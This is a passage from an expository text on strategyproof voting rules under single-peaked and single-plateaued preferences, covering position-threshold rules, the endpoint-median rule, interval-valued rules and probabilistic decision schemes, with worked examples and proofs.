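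Weights that decrease along the scale can make the outcome jump. Suppose the thresholds are 1/2, and the weight is 1 at outcome 1 and 0 at outcome 2. A lone voter who reports [1, 3] gets 1. If he drops 1 and reports [2, 3], his position is 0 at both 1 and 2, and the outcome jumps to 3.

To prevent this, Lederer requires the weights and thresholds to be compatible, which means that whenever an outcome reaches its threshold, the next one up does too. Weights that never fall are compatible with any thresholds. A weight may fall between k and k+1, below the top of the scale, only if the threshold also falls there, and the drop must satisfy

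α_k − α_{k+1} ≤ (θ_k − θ_{k+1}) · max{α_k/θ_k, (1−α_k)/(1−θ_k)}.

#### Phantom medians as a special case

If every voter reports a single outcome, the weights have no effect. The average at k is the share of peaks at or below k, and the rule selects the lowest k at which this share reaches θ_k.

A phantom median rule works the same way. The median of n peaks and n−1 phantoms is at most k when at least n of them are at or below k. If P_k phantoms are at or below k, at least n−P_k peaks must be too, so the threshold is (n−P_k)/n. For example, with four voters and phantoms at 1, 3 and 5, the thresholds are 3/4 at outcomes 1 and 2, and 1/2 at outcomes 3 and 4. When no phantom is at or below k, the formula gives 1, which is not a permitted threshold, but any threshold between (n−1)/n and 1 has the same effect.

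### Robustness and strategyproofness

A rule is robust if, when a voter drops the lowest outcome l from his interval, the result either stays the same or moves from l to l+1, and when he drops the highest outcome r, it either stays the same or moves from r to r−1. It follows that when he adds an outcome at one end, the result either stays the same or moves from the old end to the new one.

Every robust rule is strategyproof if voters have weakly single-peaked preferences and an honest ballot lists all of a voter's favourites. Suppose a voter's favourites are [l, r] and his honest ballot leads to outcome x. If x is in [l, r], he has nothing to gain by lying. Otherwise, let x be below l; the case where x is above r is symmetric. We can turn his honest ballot into any false ballot [l′, r′] one outcome at a time.

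1. If r′ is above r, extend the right end to r′. The outcome x is not at the right end, so it does not change.
2. Move the left end to l′. If this raises the left end, the outcome stays at x, which is below the interval. If it lowers the left end, the outcome can only fall or stay the same.
3. If r′ is below r, lower the right end to r′. The outcome can again only fall or stay the same.

The false ballot therefore leads to x or to a lower outcome. He likes x at least as much as any lower outcome, because x lies between that outcome and his favourites. The proof's only assumption about his ranking is that outcomes never improve as one moves away from a favourite, so ties may occur anywhere.

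Lederer also proves that robustness is equivalent to strong uncompromisingness. Under this condition, a voter can change the outcome only by moving an end of his interval past it, or by moving an end that was at the outcome away from it. Strong uncompromisingness includes plateau-invariance, and Berga and Moreno report that Moulin's generalised Condorcet winners also satisfy plateau-invariance.

Position-threshold rules are robust because dropping an end of the reported interval changes the voter's position at only one outcome. If he drops the left end l, his position at l falls from α_l to 0. This changes the result only if l was the selected outcome and no longer reaches its threshold. Outcome l+1 then wins, because compatibility ensures that it had already reached its threshold.

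If he drops r, his position at r−1 rises from α_{r−1} to 1. This changes the outcome only if r−1 now reaches its threshold and no lower outcome does. By compatibility, r then reaches its threshold too, and since its average has not changed, it also did so before. The outcome therefore moves from r to r−1.

### The five conditions

Lederer's main theorem is that a rule for reported intervals that works for any number of voters is a position-threshold rule exactly when it satisfies the five conditions below. Each rule in the last column violates the condition in its row but satisfies the other four.

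| Condition | Meaning | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Dropping an end of an interval moves the outcome with that end or not at all | Counting two-outcome intervals at their left end and longer ones at their right end, then taking the lower median |
| Reinforcement | If two separate electorates both select x, the combined electorate selects x | Selecting the lowest outcome with at least a share 1/√2 (about 71 percent) of the left ends at or below it if the number of voters, rounded up to a power of two, is 2, 8, 32 and so on, and using the right ends in the same way otherwise |
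| Right-biased continuity | Copying an electorate often enough limits the influence of any other group | Taking the upper median of all the endpoints |
| Anonymity | Exchanging ballots between voters changes nothing | Counting every even-numbered voter twice |
| Unanimity | If every voter reports only x, x wins | Always selecting 3 |

Reinforcement is called consistency in the case of single peaks. Position-threshold rules satisfy it, as a single grading curve does, because the average for a combined electorate lies between the averages for its two parts. The rule in the reinforcement row violates it, since a voter who reports [1, 3] gets 3 alone, but two such voters together get 1. The rule's irrational threshold prevents exact ties, which would make it violate right-biased continuity as well.

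Right-biased continuity applies when one electorate selects x and a second selects y. If y is at or below x, combining enough copies of the first electorate with the second must make x the outcome. If y is above x, the combined outcome only has to lie between x and some outcome that a voter in the first electorate reported.

The condition treats the two directions differently because the rule breaks ties downwards. If one voter reports 1 and another reports 5, the lower median is 1. Adding another voter at 5 changes the median to 5, no matter how many times we first copy the original pair. The condition permits this because one of the original voters also reported 5.

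The smallest-peak rule is strategyproof and consistent, but right-biased continuity excludes it because one voter at 1 outweighs any number of voters at 5. Right-biased continuity also excludes the largest-peak rule, under which one voter at 5 outweighs any number at 1. Neither rule has thresholds strictly between 0 and 1 that work for every number of voters.

#### Where the weights come from

To prove the theorem, Lederer first considers ballots with single outcomes. The rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof on these ballots, so Moulin's theorem for peaks gives the thresholds.

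Robustness explains why each outcome needs only one weight. When a voter drops an outcome from one end of their interval, the result moves by at most one step. It crosses between k and k+1 only if the interval included both outcomes before the change and includes only one afterward. Whether the result is at most k therefore depends only on whether each voter's interval lies entirely at or below k, lies entirely above k, or includes both k and k+1, regardless of how far it extends on either side.

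By anonymity, only the number of voters of each type matters. Reinforcement then implies that if two electorates select the same outcome, any mixture of them does too. Lederer uses this to show that a linear inequality separates the combinations that pass at k from those that fail. If B voters are entirely at or below k and S voters have intervals that include both k and k+1, the inequality is

B + α_k S ≥ θ_k n.

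Right-biased continuity settles the cases in which the two sides are equal.

A stronger version of unanimity, which requires the winner to belong to at least one voter's interval, narrows the class. It rules out thresholds of 3/4 at outcomes 1 and 2 and 1/2 at outcomes 3 and 4, because a rule with these thresholds selects 3 when half the voters report 1 and half report 5. Under this requirement, all thresholds below the top of the scale must be equal, and the weights may never fall.

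In an earlier draft, Lederer extends the theorem to elections for several seats. With a stronger form of reinforcement, the rule must apply a separate position-threshold rule to each seat.

### The endpoint-median rule

The endpoint-median rule sets every weight and every threshold to 1/2. It replaces each interval with two ballots, one at each end, and takes the lower median of the 2n numbers. For the plateaus [0, 10], [0, 10] and [5, 6], the endpoints are 0, 0, 5, 6, 10 and 10, so the rule selects the third lowest, 5, whereas the left-end median selects 0.

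Voters who like every outcome equally don't affect the median, because each adds one endpoint at the bottom of the scale and one at the top. If two voters are indifferent in this way and the third voter's only favourite is 9, the endpoints are 0, 0, 9, 9, 10 and 10, and 9 wins, as efficiency requires.

Lederer proves that this is the only position-threshold rule that meets two further conditions:

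- The majority criterion requires x to win if more than half of the voters report only x.
- Strong unanimity requires that if the voters' intervals have any outcomes in common, one of these outcomes wins.

The majority criterion determines the thresholds. If the threshold at 3 were 0.4, the rule would select 3 when 45 percent of voters report 3 and 55 percent report the top of the scale. If it were 0.6, the rule would not select 3 when 55 percent report 3 and 45 percent report the top.

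Strong unanimity fixes the weights at 1/2. Suppose the weight at 3 is 0.4, six voters report [3, 4] and a seventh reports only 3. The average at 3 is (1 + 6 × 0.4)/7, or about 0.49, so the rule does not select 3, although it is the only outcome in all seven intervals. If the weight is 0.6 and the seventh voter reports only 4, the average at 3 is 3.6/7, or about 0.51, and the rule selects 3 although only 4 is in every interval. Weights closer to 1/2 cause the same failures when there are more voters.

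The endpoint-median rule is also the only position-threshold rule with the following two symmetries. Moving every interval one step up the scale moves the outcome up one step. Reversing the scale reverses the outcome, unless an average equals its threshold. Such an equality occurs with the intervals [0, 10], [0, 10] and [5, 6], where the average at 5 equals the threshold of 1/2. Lederer regards the rule as the correct extension of the median to intervals, but its choice of 5 over 6 in this example is a tie-break.

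#### Efficiency

For single-plateaued preferences, the endpoint-median rule is Pareto efficient. Let x be the outcome, which is the nth lowest of the 2n endpoints.

A higher outcome could benefit someone and harm nobody only if every plateau ended above x and at least one also began above x. Fewer than n endpoints would then be at or below x, which contradicts x's position in the list. The same could be true of a lower outcome only if every plateau began below x and at least one also ended below x. More than n endpoints would then be below x, which is also impossible.

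Ties outside the plateau can make the rule inefficient, although it is still strategyproof. Suppose three voters report 1, [5, 9] and 9. The endpoints are 1, 1, 5, 9, 9 and 9, so the outcome is 5. If the first voter dislikes 5 and everything above it equally, 9 is better for the third voter and no worse for the other two. The rule cannot take this into account because voters report only their favourites.

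#### Intervals as compromises

Voters may report intervals for reasons other than having several favourites. Lederer suggests that some may be unable to identify a single best budget, and that others may list meeting times besides their favourite to help the group agree.

A voter who reports a wider interval as a compromise can get a worse outcome. If two voters have peaks 3 and 9 and report only those, the endpoints are 3, 3, 9 and 9, and the endpoint-median rule selects 3. If the first voter instead reports [3, 6], the endpoints become 3, 6, 9 and 9, and the rule selects 6. Because the rule is strategyproof, a voter with a single peak can never do better by reporting a wider interval than by reporting the peak alone.

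### What reinforcement adds

Moulin's 1980 theorem applies to a fixed group of voters. Reinforcement requires a rule that is defined for every number of voters and whose choices for small groups constrain its choices for large ones. The 1984 paper has a separate theorem on how to choose the fixed ballots as the number of voters changes.

Without reinforcement, even a robust rule may have no fixed weights. The following example is a smaller version of one of Lederer's, with four voters and two outcomes, 1 and 2. The threshold at outcome 1 is 1/2, and a voter who reports [1, 2] has position 1/2 − e/8 at that outcome, where e is the number of voters who report only 2.

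| Ballots | Average at 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two report 1, two report 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| All four report [1, 2] | 1/2 | 1 |
| One reports 1, one reports 2, two report [1, 2] | 7/16 | 2 |

The third electorate combines half of the first with half of the second. With a fixed weight, its average would be midway between the other two averages. Any position-threshold rule that selects 1 for the first two electorates must therefore select 1 for the third.

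The rule in the table is nevertheless robust, anonymous and unanimous. If a voter drops 1 from his interval, the outcome can only move from 1 to 2, and if he drops 2, it can only move from 2 to 1. If we also define the rule for two voters, replacing e/8 with e/4, it violates reinforcement. Two voters who report 1 and 2 get 1, and so do two who both report [1, 2], but the four together get 2.

### Strategyproof rules outside the class

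For a fixed group of voters, every position-threshold rule fits Berga's two-stage description. In the first stage, the tie-break picks the point in each reported interval that is nearest to the outcome. The second stage applies the phantom median that the rule uses for single-outcome ballots. Not every rule that fits the description is a position-threshold rule, because many strategyproof tie-breaks are not robust.

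Berga and Moreno's rule, for example, selects 5 if it is on every plateau and otherwise selects the largest left end. If two voters report [3, 7] and the third extends his ballot from [3, 4] to [3, 5], the outcome jumps from 3 to 5. Strategyproofness permits this jump because he likes both outcomes equally if his true favourites are [3, 5]. The jump violates robustness, which allows extending his right end from 4 to 5 to change the outcome only if it moves from 4 to 5.

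If we replace robustness with strategyproofness in Lederer's theorem, more rules qualify, including ones that give each interval its own set of positions. In the example from the table of conditions, the rule counts voters with two favourites at their left end and voters with more at their right end. A voter loses nothing by reporting honestly, since the rule always counts him at one of his favourites. But if he is the only voter and shortens his ballot from [1, 3] to [1, 2], the outcome moves from 3 to 1.

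Other strategyproof rules, such as a majority vote between 0 and 10, need more information than an interval of favourites.

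## Rules that return an interval

A committee can choose a range of outcomes instead of a single point. A town can set aside a stretch of road for parking, or list several neighbouring sites for a hospital, and choose the exact spot later. With peaks 2, 3, 7 and 9, a rule might return every outcome from the lower median to the upper median, which is the interval [3, 7]. Rodríguez-Álvarez (2025), in *Strategy-Proof Social Choice Correspondences and Single-Peaked Preferences*, argues for shortlists with the example of 100 voters split equally between two alternatives. The median has to be one of the two, while a shortlist keeps both open until the society has more information.

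The voter at 3 can change this interval to [2, 7] by reporting 0. His preference ranks only single outcomes, so we cannot say whether he gains until we know how he compares intervals.

### Comparing intervals by their best and worst outcomes

A preference extension is an assumption that turns a voter's preferences over alternatives into preferences over sets of them. Suppose the voter at 3 can change the interval from [3, 7] to [2, 7] by reporting 0. If he compares intervals by their best outcome, he likes both equally because both contain 3. If he compares them by their worst outcome, [2, 7] is no better for him because it also contains 7, the worst outcome in [3, 7]. He therefore gains nothing by reporting 0 under either extension.

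In 2020, Klaus and Protopapas extended Moulin's theorem to intervals using the best–worst extension of preferences. Under this extension, a voter likes interval X at least as much as interval Y if he likes the best outcome in X at least as much as the best in Y, and the worst in X at least as much as the worst in Y. He strictly prefers X if at least one of these comparisons is strict. The table shows which interval a voter with peak 3 prefers under five extensions.

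| What the voter compares | [3, 7] or [2, 7], if he prefers 2 to 7 | [3, 7] or [2, 7], if he prefers 7 to 2 | [3, 7] or [4, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome only | Equal | Equal | [3, 7] |
| Worst outcome only | Equal | [3, 7] | [4, 5] |
| Best, then worst to break ties | Equal | [3, 7] | [3, 7] |
| Worst, then best to break ties | Equal | [3, 7] | [4, 5] |
| Best and worst together | Equal | [3, 7] | No ranking |

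The best–worst extension does not rank [3, 7] and [4, 5], because the first has the better best outcome and the second has the better worst outcome. Klaus and Protopapas define a rule as strategyproof if voting honestly always gives a voter an interval at least as good as any he could get by lying. A lie therefore must not produce even an interval that he cannot compare with the honest one. A rule is strategyproof in this sense exactly when neither optimists, who look only at the best outcome, nor pessimists, who look only at the worst, can gain by lying. Voters who use one of these comparisons to break ties in the other then have no reason to lie either.

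The extension suits voters who know which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is, such as a driver who will find a space somewhere in a parking zone. It does not suit voters who weigh probabilities. If the final outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, its average distance from 3 is 2 for [3, 7] and 1.7 for [2, 7]. A voter at 3 who wants to minimise that distance would therefore report 0.

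When voters can rank three or more alternatives in any order, allowing ties does not avoid the problem that Gibbard and Satterthwaite found. *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) generalises their theorem to rules that can return several winners. The usual statement of the result is that if each alternative can win alone, and neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate the rule, then the rule has a weak dictator, a voter whose favourite is always among the winners. *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem* (Ianovski, 2016) shows that this is equivalent to the original statement.

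### A median for each end

With single-peaked preferences, there are many strategyproof interval rules without a weak dictator. Klaus and Protopapas construct them from two generalised median voter schemes, one for each end of the interval. The designer chooses two coalition parameters for every group S, α_S for the lower end and β_S for the upper end, with α_S ≤ β_S. As before, enlarging a group never raises its parameters. The rule returns

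[med(p, α), med(p, β)],

where p is the list of peaks. As in Ching's augmented median, α and β here stand for the n+1 parameters that belong to the empty group, the lowest voter, the two lowest voters, and so on. Klaus and Protopapas call these rules generalised median correspondences.

For example, with two voters, the lower end could follow the familiar rule with parameters 4 and 6, while the upper end uses parameter 5 for voter 1 and 8 for voter 2. For both ends, the empty group has parameter 10 and the group of both voters has parameter 0.

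| p₁ | p₂ | Lower end | Upper end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 | [4, 5] |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 8 | [6, 8] |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 alone |
| 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 | [7, 8] |

If the rule treats voters alike, each end of the interval has its own list of n+1 phantoms. With the lowest phantom in each list at 0 and the highest at 10, the designer chooses the other n−1 in each list. For peaks at 2, 3, 7 and 9, different choices give the following intervals.

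| Phantoms for the lower end | Phantoms for the upper end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10 | 0, 10, 10 | [3, 7] |
| 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10 | [2, 9] |
| 0, 4, 10 | 0, 6, 10 | [4, 6] |
| 0, 0, 10 | 0, 5, 10 | [3, 5] |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0, 5, 10 | 5 alone |

The rule in the first row, which returns everything between the lower and upper medians, is also ordinal and neutral. When the number of voters is even, no anonymous rule that selects a single outcome has both symmetries. The interval rule is ordinal because stretching the scale moves the interval's ends along with the peaks, and neutral because reversing the scale swaps the lower and upper medians.

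#### Why honesty is safe

With the other ballots fixed, each end of the interval follows a one-voter rule, so it is the point in some fixed range nearest to the voter's ballot. A voter therefore cannot move either end toward his peak by misreporting it, so he gains nothing by lying.

- If his peak is strictly inside the interval, his favourite is already in it. He can only push the ends outwards, and adding outcomes cannot improve the worst one.
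- If his peak is below the interval, the lower end is the best outcome and the upper end is the worst. He can only raise them, which makes both worse for him.
- If his peak is at the lower end, his favourite is in the interval, and the worst outcome is the upper end. He cannot lower the upper end unless it too is at his peak, in which case he has nothing to gain.

The same reasoning applies to peaks at or above the upper end. In the running example, the voter at 3 could report 5 and change [3, 7] to [5, 7], but this removes his favourite point, 3, and keeps 7.

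### Why there are no other tops-only rules

Klaus and Protopapas prove that a rule that returns intervals is strategyproof and tops-only exactly when it is a generalised median correspondence. Such a rule also has both properties exactly when each end of the interval is uncompromising.

The main step of the proof shows that each end of the interval is a generalised median voter scheme. Suppose a voter with peak 3 gets [4, 6] by voting honestly under a strategyproof, tops-only rule.

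If a strategyproof rule returns [4, 6] when a voter with peak 3 votes truthfully, he cannot lower the interval's lower end by casting a different ballot. Some voters with peak 3 prefer every point below 4 to 4 itself. For them, 4 is the best outcome in [4, 6], so any interval that reached below 4 would contain an outcome they like more. The rule returns the same interval for every truthful voter with peak 3, so none of them can have a ballot that produces an interval reaching below 4.

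He cannot lower the upper end either. Some voters with peak 3 prefer everything below 6 to 6. For them, an interval that ended below 6 would contain only outcomes better than 6, the worst outcome in [4, 6].

If the voter's peak is 5 instead, the argument about the upper end still works, and its mirror image shows that he cannot raise the lower end. In general, no voter can lower an end that is above his peak or raise an end that is below it. Jennings and colleagues give this condition as the test for strategyproofness for a single outcome. So each end, taken alone, is a strategyproof, tops-only rule, and has the min–max form by Moulin's theorem.

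As with single-outcome rules, the results at the extreme profiles give the parameters. When the voters in S report 0 and the others report 10, the rule returns [α_S, β_S], so α_S cannot exceed β_S.

For a voter whose peak is below the interval, the best outcome is the nearer end and the worst is the farther end, so the proof needs both comparisons in the best–worst extension to show that the voter cannot gain by moving either end.

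Klaus and Protopapas give a longer proof that does not rely on Moulin's theorem. They first show that both ends of the interval are uncompromising, which gives the one-voter formula for each end. They then start from a profile where everyone reports 10 and replace these reports with the real peaks one at a time, from lowest to highest, checking at each step that both ends match the median formula.

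Strategyproofness and tops-onlyness are both needed. The rule that returns only the midpoint of the lowest and highest peaks is tops-only but manipulable. A strategyproof rule that is not tops-only is harder to find, and it shows how intervals differ from single outcomes.

### Rules that can return any single outcome

For rules that select one outcome, the tops-only assumption is unnecessary if every outcome can win. The corresponding condition for rules that return an interval is voter sovereignty, which requires that for every outcome x, some profile makes the rule return x alone. A rule that always returns [4, 6] is strategyproof and tops-only but violates this condition.

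Klaus and Protopapas prove that a rule is strategyproof and satisfies voter sovereignty exactly when it is an efficient generalised median correspondence. For such a rule, the empty group has parameter 10 and the group of all voters has parameter 0 in both parameter lists.

An interval is efficient if, under the best–worst extension, no other interval is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. This holds exactly when the interval lies between the lowest and highest peaks. Suppose an interval lies in this range and a second interval is at least as good for every voter. The second cannot extend higher, because the first interval's upper end is the worst outcome for the voter with the lowest peak. It cannot extend lower, because the lower end is the worst outcome for the voter with the highest peak. It must also include the lower and upper ends, which are the best outcomes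 for these two voters respectively, so the two intervals are the same. Conversely, if an interval extends partly outside the range, cutting off the excess improves at least one voter's worst outcome and harms nobody. If it lies entirely outside, every voter prefers the peak nearest to it.

Sovereignty leads to unanimity, which leads to efficiency. When all peaks are at x, the rule returns only x, by the same argument that shows strategyproof onto rules are unanimous.

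For two voters, efficiency now follows quickly. Suppose the peaks are 3 and 7 and the interval extends up to 8. The voter at 3 then has a worst outcome of 8 or something he likes even less. If he reports 7 instead, unanimity makes 7 the only outcome, so his worst outcome improves, which strategyproofness forbids. With more voters, Klaus and Protopapas move the voters to the highest peak one at a time. The longest part of the proof then shows that the rule can depend only on the peaks, so their first theorem applies.

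#### How much efficiency promises

By this standard [3, 7] is efficient in the running example, but the standard is weak because the best–worst extension leaves many intervals unranked. If all four voters were pessimists, they would all prefer the single outcome 5. The worst outcome in [3, 7] is 7 for the voters at 2 and 3, and 3 for the voters at 7 and 9, and 5 lies between each voter's peak and worst outcome.

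If all four were optimists, [2, 9] would be better for the voters at 2 and 9 and just as good for the other two. For optimists, any interval that contains every voter's peak is efficient, though Klaus and Protopapas describe the shortest such interval, from the lowest peak to the highest, as the only efficient choice.

Strategyproofness holds more generally. Under the rule that returns [3, 7], none of these voters has a reason to lie, whether they are optimists, pessimists or a mixture.

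### A continuous rule that uses more than the peaks

Ching showed that continuity can replace tops-only in the theorem for single outcomes. For intervals, the natural version of continuity requires both endpoints to move only slightly when a voter's preference changes slightly. Klaus and Protopapas found a rule that is continuous in this sense and strategyproof but not tops-only.

The rule assigns each voter a number and returns the interval [0, r*], where r* is the largest of these numbers. A voter's number is the outcome above his peak that he likes exactly as much as 0, or 10 if he prefers everything above his peak to 0.

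Suppose three voters have peaks 1, 2 and 3 and care only about distance. The first likes 0 as much as 2, the second likes it as much as 4, and the third likes it as much as 6, so the rule returns [0, 6]. The interval contains every voter's favourite, so no voter can improve their best outcome by misreporting. The worst outcome for the voter at 3 is 0, which the rule always includes. The worst outcome for the other two is 6, which they cannot remove because it comes from the third voter's ballot.

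Two voters with the same peak can affect this rule's result differently. If the voter at 3 were indifferent between 0 and 9, rather than between 0 and 6, the result would be [0, 9].

The proof for tops-only rules fails here because the upper end, taken alone, is manipulable. The voter at 3 could lower it from 6 to 4, which is closer to his peak, by reporting a peak of 1. He gains nothing from this because 0 remains in the interval and is as bad for him as 6. An interval rule can therefore be strategyproof even if one of its ends would not be strategyproof as a single-outcome rule.

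The same rule is a counterexample when all preferences are symmetric, because every rule is then tops-only, but this one is not uncompromising. If one voter has peak 2 and everyone else has peak 0, the result is [0, 4], but it changes to [0, 6] if that voter reports peak 3.

Since 0 is always in the interval, the rule violates voter sovereignty. Requiring sovereignty eliminates the exceptions, even for symmetric preferences. Massó and Moreno de Barreda found a similar pattern for single outcomes, where symmetric preferences allow new strategyproof rules but no new efficient ones.

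### Favours between voters

With single outcomes, a group of voters who change the result of a min–max rule by lying always includes someone who ends up worse off. Intervals lose this property. Klaus and Protopapas give an example with three voters who care only about distance, with peaks at 0, 5 and 10 once we rescale it to run from 0 to 10. The rule returns the interval from the lowest peak to the second lowest, so the phantoms are 0, 0, 0 and 10 for the lower end and 0, 0, 10 and 10 for the upper end. (Their manuscript gives two-voter groups a parameter at the top of the scale instead of the bottom, which would make the lower-end parameter rise as a group grows.)

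If everyone reports honestly, the result is [0, 5]. If the voter at 5 reports 6, it becomes [0, 6]. The interval still contains his favourite, and his worst outcome is still 0, so he is no worse off. The voter at 10 is better off because his best outcome moves from 5 to 6, but the voter at 0 is worse off because that same move makes his worst outcome more distant.

The running example allows a similar favour. If the voter at 3 prefers 2 to 7, he can report 0 and change the interval from [3, 7] to [2, 7]. This leaves him no worse off, since both intervals have the same best and worst outcomes for him, but the new one includes the favourite outcome of the voter at 2.

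A generalised median correspondence does still prevent any group from lying so that every member strictly gains. We can prove this in two steps.

1. No end can move inwards. To raise the lower end, a group needs a member whose peak is at or below it, by the result for single outcomes. The lower end is that member's best outcome in the interval, so raising it harms him. The same holds in reverse for the upper end.
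2. If neither end moves inwards, nobody's worst outcome improves, so every member must gain through a better best outcome. Suppose a member gains because the lower end falls. To lower it, the group needs a member whose peak is at or above it. This second member must also get a better best outcome, so his peak must be above the whole interval. But then the lower end is his worst outcome, and lowering it harms him. The argument for the upper end is symmetric.

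When a rule returns an interval, then, one voter can help another without being worse off. De and colleagues studied the same problem for voters who are indifferent between all outcomes. Here it arises even though every voter has a single peak, because the interval can change while a particular voter's best and worst outcomes in it stay the same.

### Intervals of a fixed length

*Strategy-proof interval-social choice correspondences over extended single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Khare, 2024) studies rules that return a fixed number L of neighbouring alternatives from a finite line, when voters rank the alternatives without ties. The fixed number matters when, for example, a town needs exactly three adjacent plots for a hospital.

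The Duggan–Schwartz theorem does not apply to such rules when L is at least 2, since no alternative can win alone. Ianovski and Wilson (2016), in *Manipulability of consular election rules*, point out this limit for elections that must fill several seats. As a partial replacement, they prove that for committees of two with unrestricted preferences, a strategyproof rule has a dictator unless it amounts to two separate single-winner rules that never choose the same candidate.

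#### The responsive extension

When an interval of fixed length shifts by one place, it loses one alternative and gains another. Bhattacharya and Khare call an extension responsive if the voter prefers the new interval exactly when he prefers the alternative it gains to the one it loses. For example, he prefers {2, 3, 4} to {1, 2, 3} if and only if he prefers 4 to 1.

The best–worst extension ranks neighbouring intervals the same way responsiveness does. Responsiveness imposes no direct condition on intervals further apart, such as {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, but single-peakedness can constrain these comparisons indirectly. A voter's L best alternatives always form an interval, and Bhattacharya and Khare prove that the voter's preference over intervals is single-peaked around that interval if and only if the extension is responsive.

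To see why, suppose the interval moves up the line one point at a time, and a voter prefers 1 to 4, so he would rather keep {1, 2, 3} than move to {2, 3, 4}. Then his peak must be below 4, because otherwise he would prefer 4 to 1. The next shift replaces 2 with 5, which also makes him worse off. If his peak is at 2 or higher, he prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 4, and 4 to 5. If his peak is below 2, he prefers 2 to 5 because 2 is closer to his peak. So once a shift makes him worse off, every later shift does too.

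#### The median of intervals

A generalised median-interval rule orders the n voters' favourite intervals and n−1 fixed intervals from left to right and returns the median. Bhattacharya and Khare illustrate it with three voters, five alternatives and L = 3.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | Favourite interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 | {3, 4, 5} |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | {2, 3, 4} |

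If the fixed intervals are {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, the median of these and the three voters' favourite intervals is {2, 3, 4}. This is not the favourite interval of voter 2, who has the median peak. Voter 3 has the highest peak, but his favourite interval is lower than voter 2's because he prefers the alternatives below his peak to the one above it.

The outcome therefore depends on more than the peaks. If voter 3 ranked the alternatives 4, 5, 3, 2, 1, his peak would still be 4, but his favourite interval and the outcome would both be {3, 4, 5}. The rule needs only each voter's L best alternatives, not the whole ranking.

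Bhattacharya and Khare prove that, with responsive extensions, the anonymous, strategyproof and interval-efficient rules are exactly the generalised median-interval rules. A rule is interval efficient if any interval that some voter prefers to the result is worse for some other voter. These rules are Moulin's efficient phantom median rules with each interval treated as a point on a new line, and when L = 1 the two classes coincide. The proof needs extra work because voters submit rankings of alternatives. Bhattacharya and Khare must first show that two rankings with the same L best alternatives always have the same effect.

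#### Which extensions the theorem needs

The theorem holds if voters with the same favourite interval may rank the intervals on either side of it differently. The proof uses this freedom, and without it other rules also qualify.

Suppose L = 3, with two voters and five alternatives, and take a responsive extension in which everyone whose favourite is {2, 3, 4} prefers {1, 2, 3} to {3, 4, 5}. Consider the rule that returns {3, 4, 5} if it is either voter's favourite, {2, 3, 4} if it is both voters' favourite, and {1, 2, 3} otherwise. A voter who favours {2, 3, 4} gets {1, 2, 3} if the other voter favours that interval, and he can only change the outcome to {3, 4, 5}, which he likes less. No other voter can gain by lying either. The rule is anonymous, strategyproof and interval efficient, but it is not a median. It returns the lower interval when the favourites are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4},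 and the higher one when they are {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, so no single fixed interval makes the outcome a median in both cases. A voter who favoured {2, 3, 4} but preferred {3, 4, 5} to {1, 2, 3} could manipulate the rule.

If an extension is not responsive, some median-interval rule is manipulable. Suppose a voter's favourite is {1, 2, 3} but he prefers {3, 4, 5} to {2, 3, 4}. Everyone else favours {2, 3, 4}, and all the fixed intervals are {3, 4, 5}, so the rule picks the highest reported favourite. The result is {2, 3, 4} if he reports honestly, but he can get {3, 4, 5} by reporting it as his favourite.

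#### When voters have a least favourite point

Medians work for fixed-length intervals because preferences are single-peaked, not because extensions are responsive. A preference is single-dipped if it has one worst alternative, the dip, and alternatives get better with distance from it on either side. Residents may have such preferences about the site of a waste dump. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (2026) shows that under suitable responsive extensions, a unanimous and strategyproof rule can return only the two intervals at the ends of the line. If the rule is also anonymous, it chooses between them by a threshold on the number of votes.

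Some common extensions are not "suitable". Suppose a voter ranks four alternatives 1, 4, 3, 2 from best to worst, the rule returns two neighbours, and he compares pairs by their worst member first. He then prefers {3, 4} to {1, 2}, although 1 is his favourite alternative, because {1, 2} also contains his dip, 2. If a voter's preference is single-peaked and the extension is responsive, his favourite interval always contains his peak.

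## Rules that return a set from which chance selects

Suppose four voters have peaks at 2, 3, 7 and 9, and the rule returns the lower and upper medians, 3 and 7, one of which is selected by a fair coin toss. If the voter at 3 reports 0 instead, the toss is between 2 and 7. He still has an even chance of getting 7, but the other possible outcome is now 2 rather than his peak, so he is worse off.

An even draw from the whole interval [3, 7] does not work as well. It can give the voter at 3 a reason to report 0, because that report widens the interval to [2, 7] and makes outcomes near 7 less likely.

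### Strategyproof lotteries

A lottery rule assigns a probability to each outcome instead of selecting one. It is strategyproof if an honest ballot always gives a voter at least as much expected utility as any other ballot, for every utility function that fits his ranking of the outcomes. This is equivalent to stochastic dominance, which means that for every outcome x, an honest ballot gives him at least as high a chance as any other ballot of getting an outcome he likes at least as much as x.

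Suppose the voter at 3 prefers 2 to 7. An honest report gives him a 1/2 chance of getting his favourite, while reporting 0 gives him no chance of it. Either ballot gives him a 1/2 chance of an outcome he likes at least as much as 2. The honest lottery therefore dominates the other, however strongly he prefers 3 to 2.

The coin toss is worse than a certain outcome of 5 for voters who dislike risk. If voters want to minimise the expected squared distance from their peaks, all four prefer the certain outcome. It reduces that distance from 8 to 4 for the voters at 3 and 7, and also reduces it by 4 for the other two. Adding a phantom at 5 makes 5 the outcome.

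### Fixed ballots with probabilities

In *Strategy-proof probabilistic decision schemes for one-dimensional single-peaked preferences* (2002), Ehlers, Peters and Storcken extended Moulin's theorem to lotteries. They replaced the coalition parameter for each group S of voters with a fixed probabilistic ballot, D_S, which is the lottery the rule produces when everyone in S reports 0 and everyone else reports 10.

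Let D_S(x) be the probability that this lottery gives an outcome of x or lower. Adding voters to S never lowers D_S(x), just as adding voters to a group never raises its parameter in the min–max formula. If the rule is unanimous, then with probability 1 the ballot of the empty group gives 10 and the ballot of the group of all voters gives 0.

At an ordinary profile, let S(x) be the group of voters with peaks at or below x. Then

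the probability that the outcome is at most x = D_{S(x)}(x).

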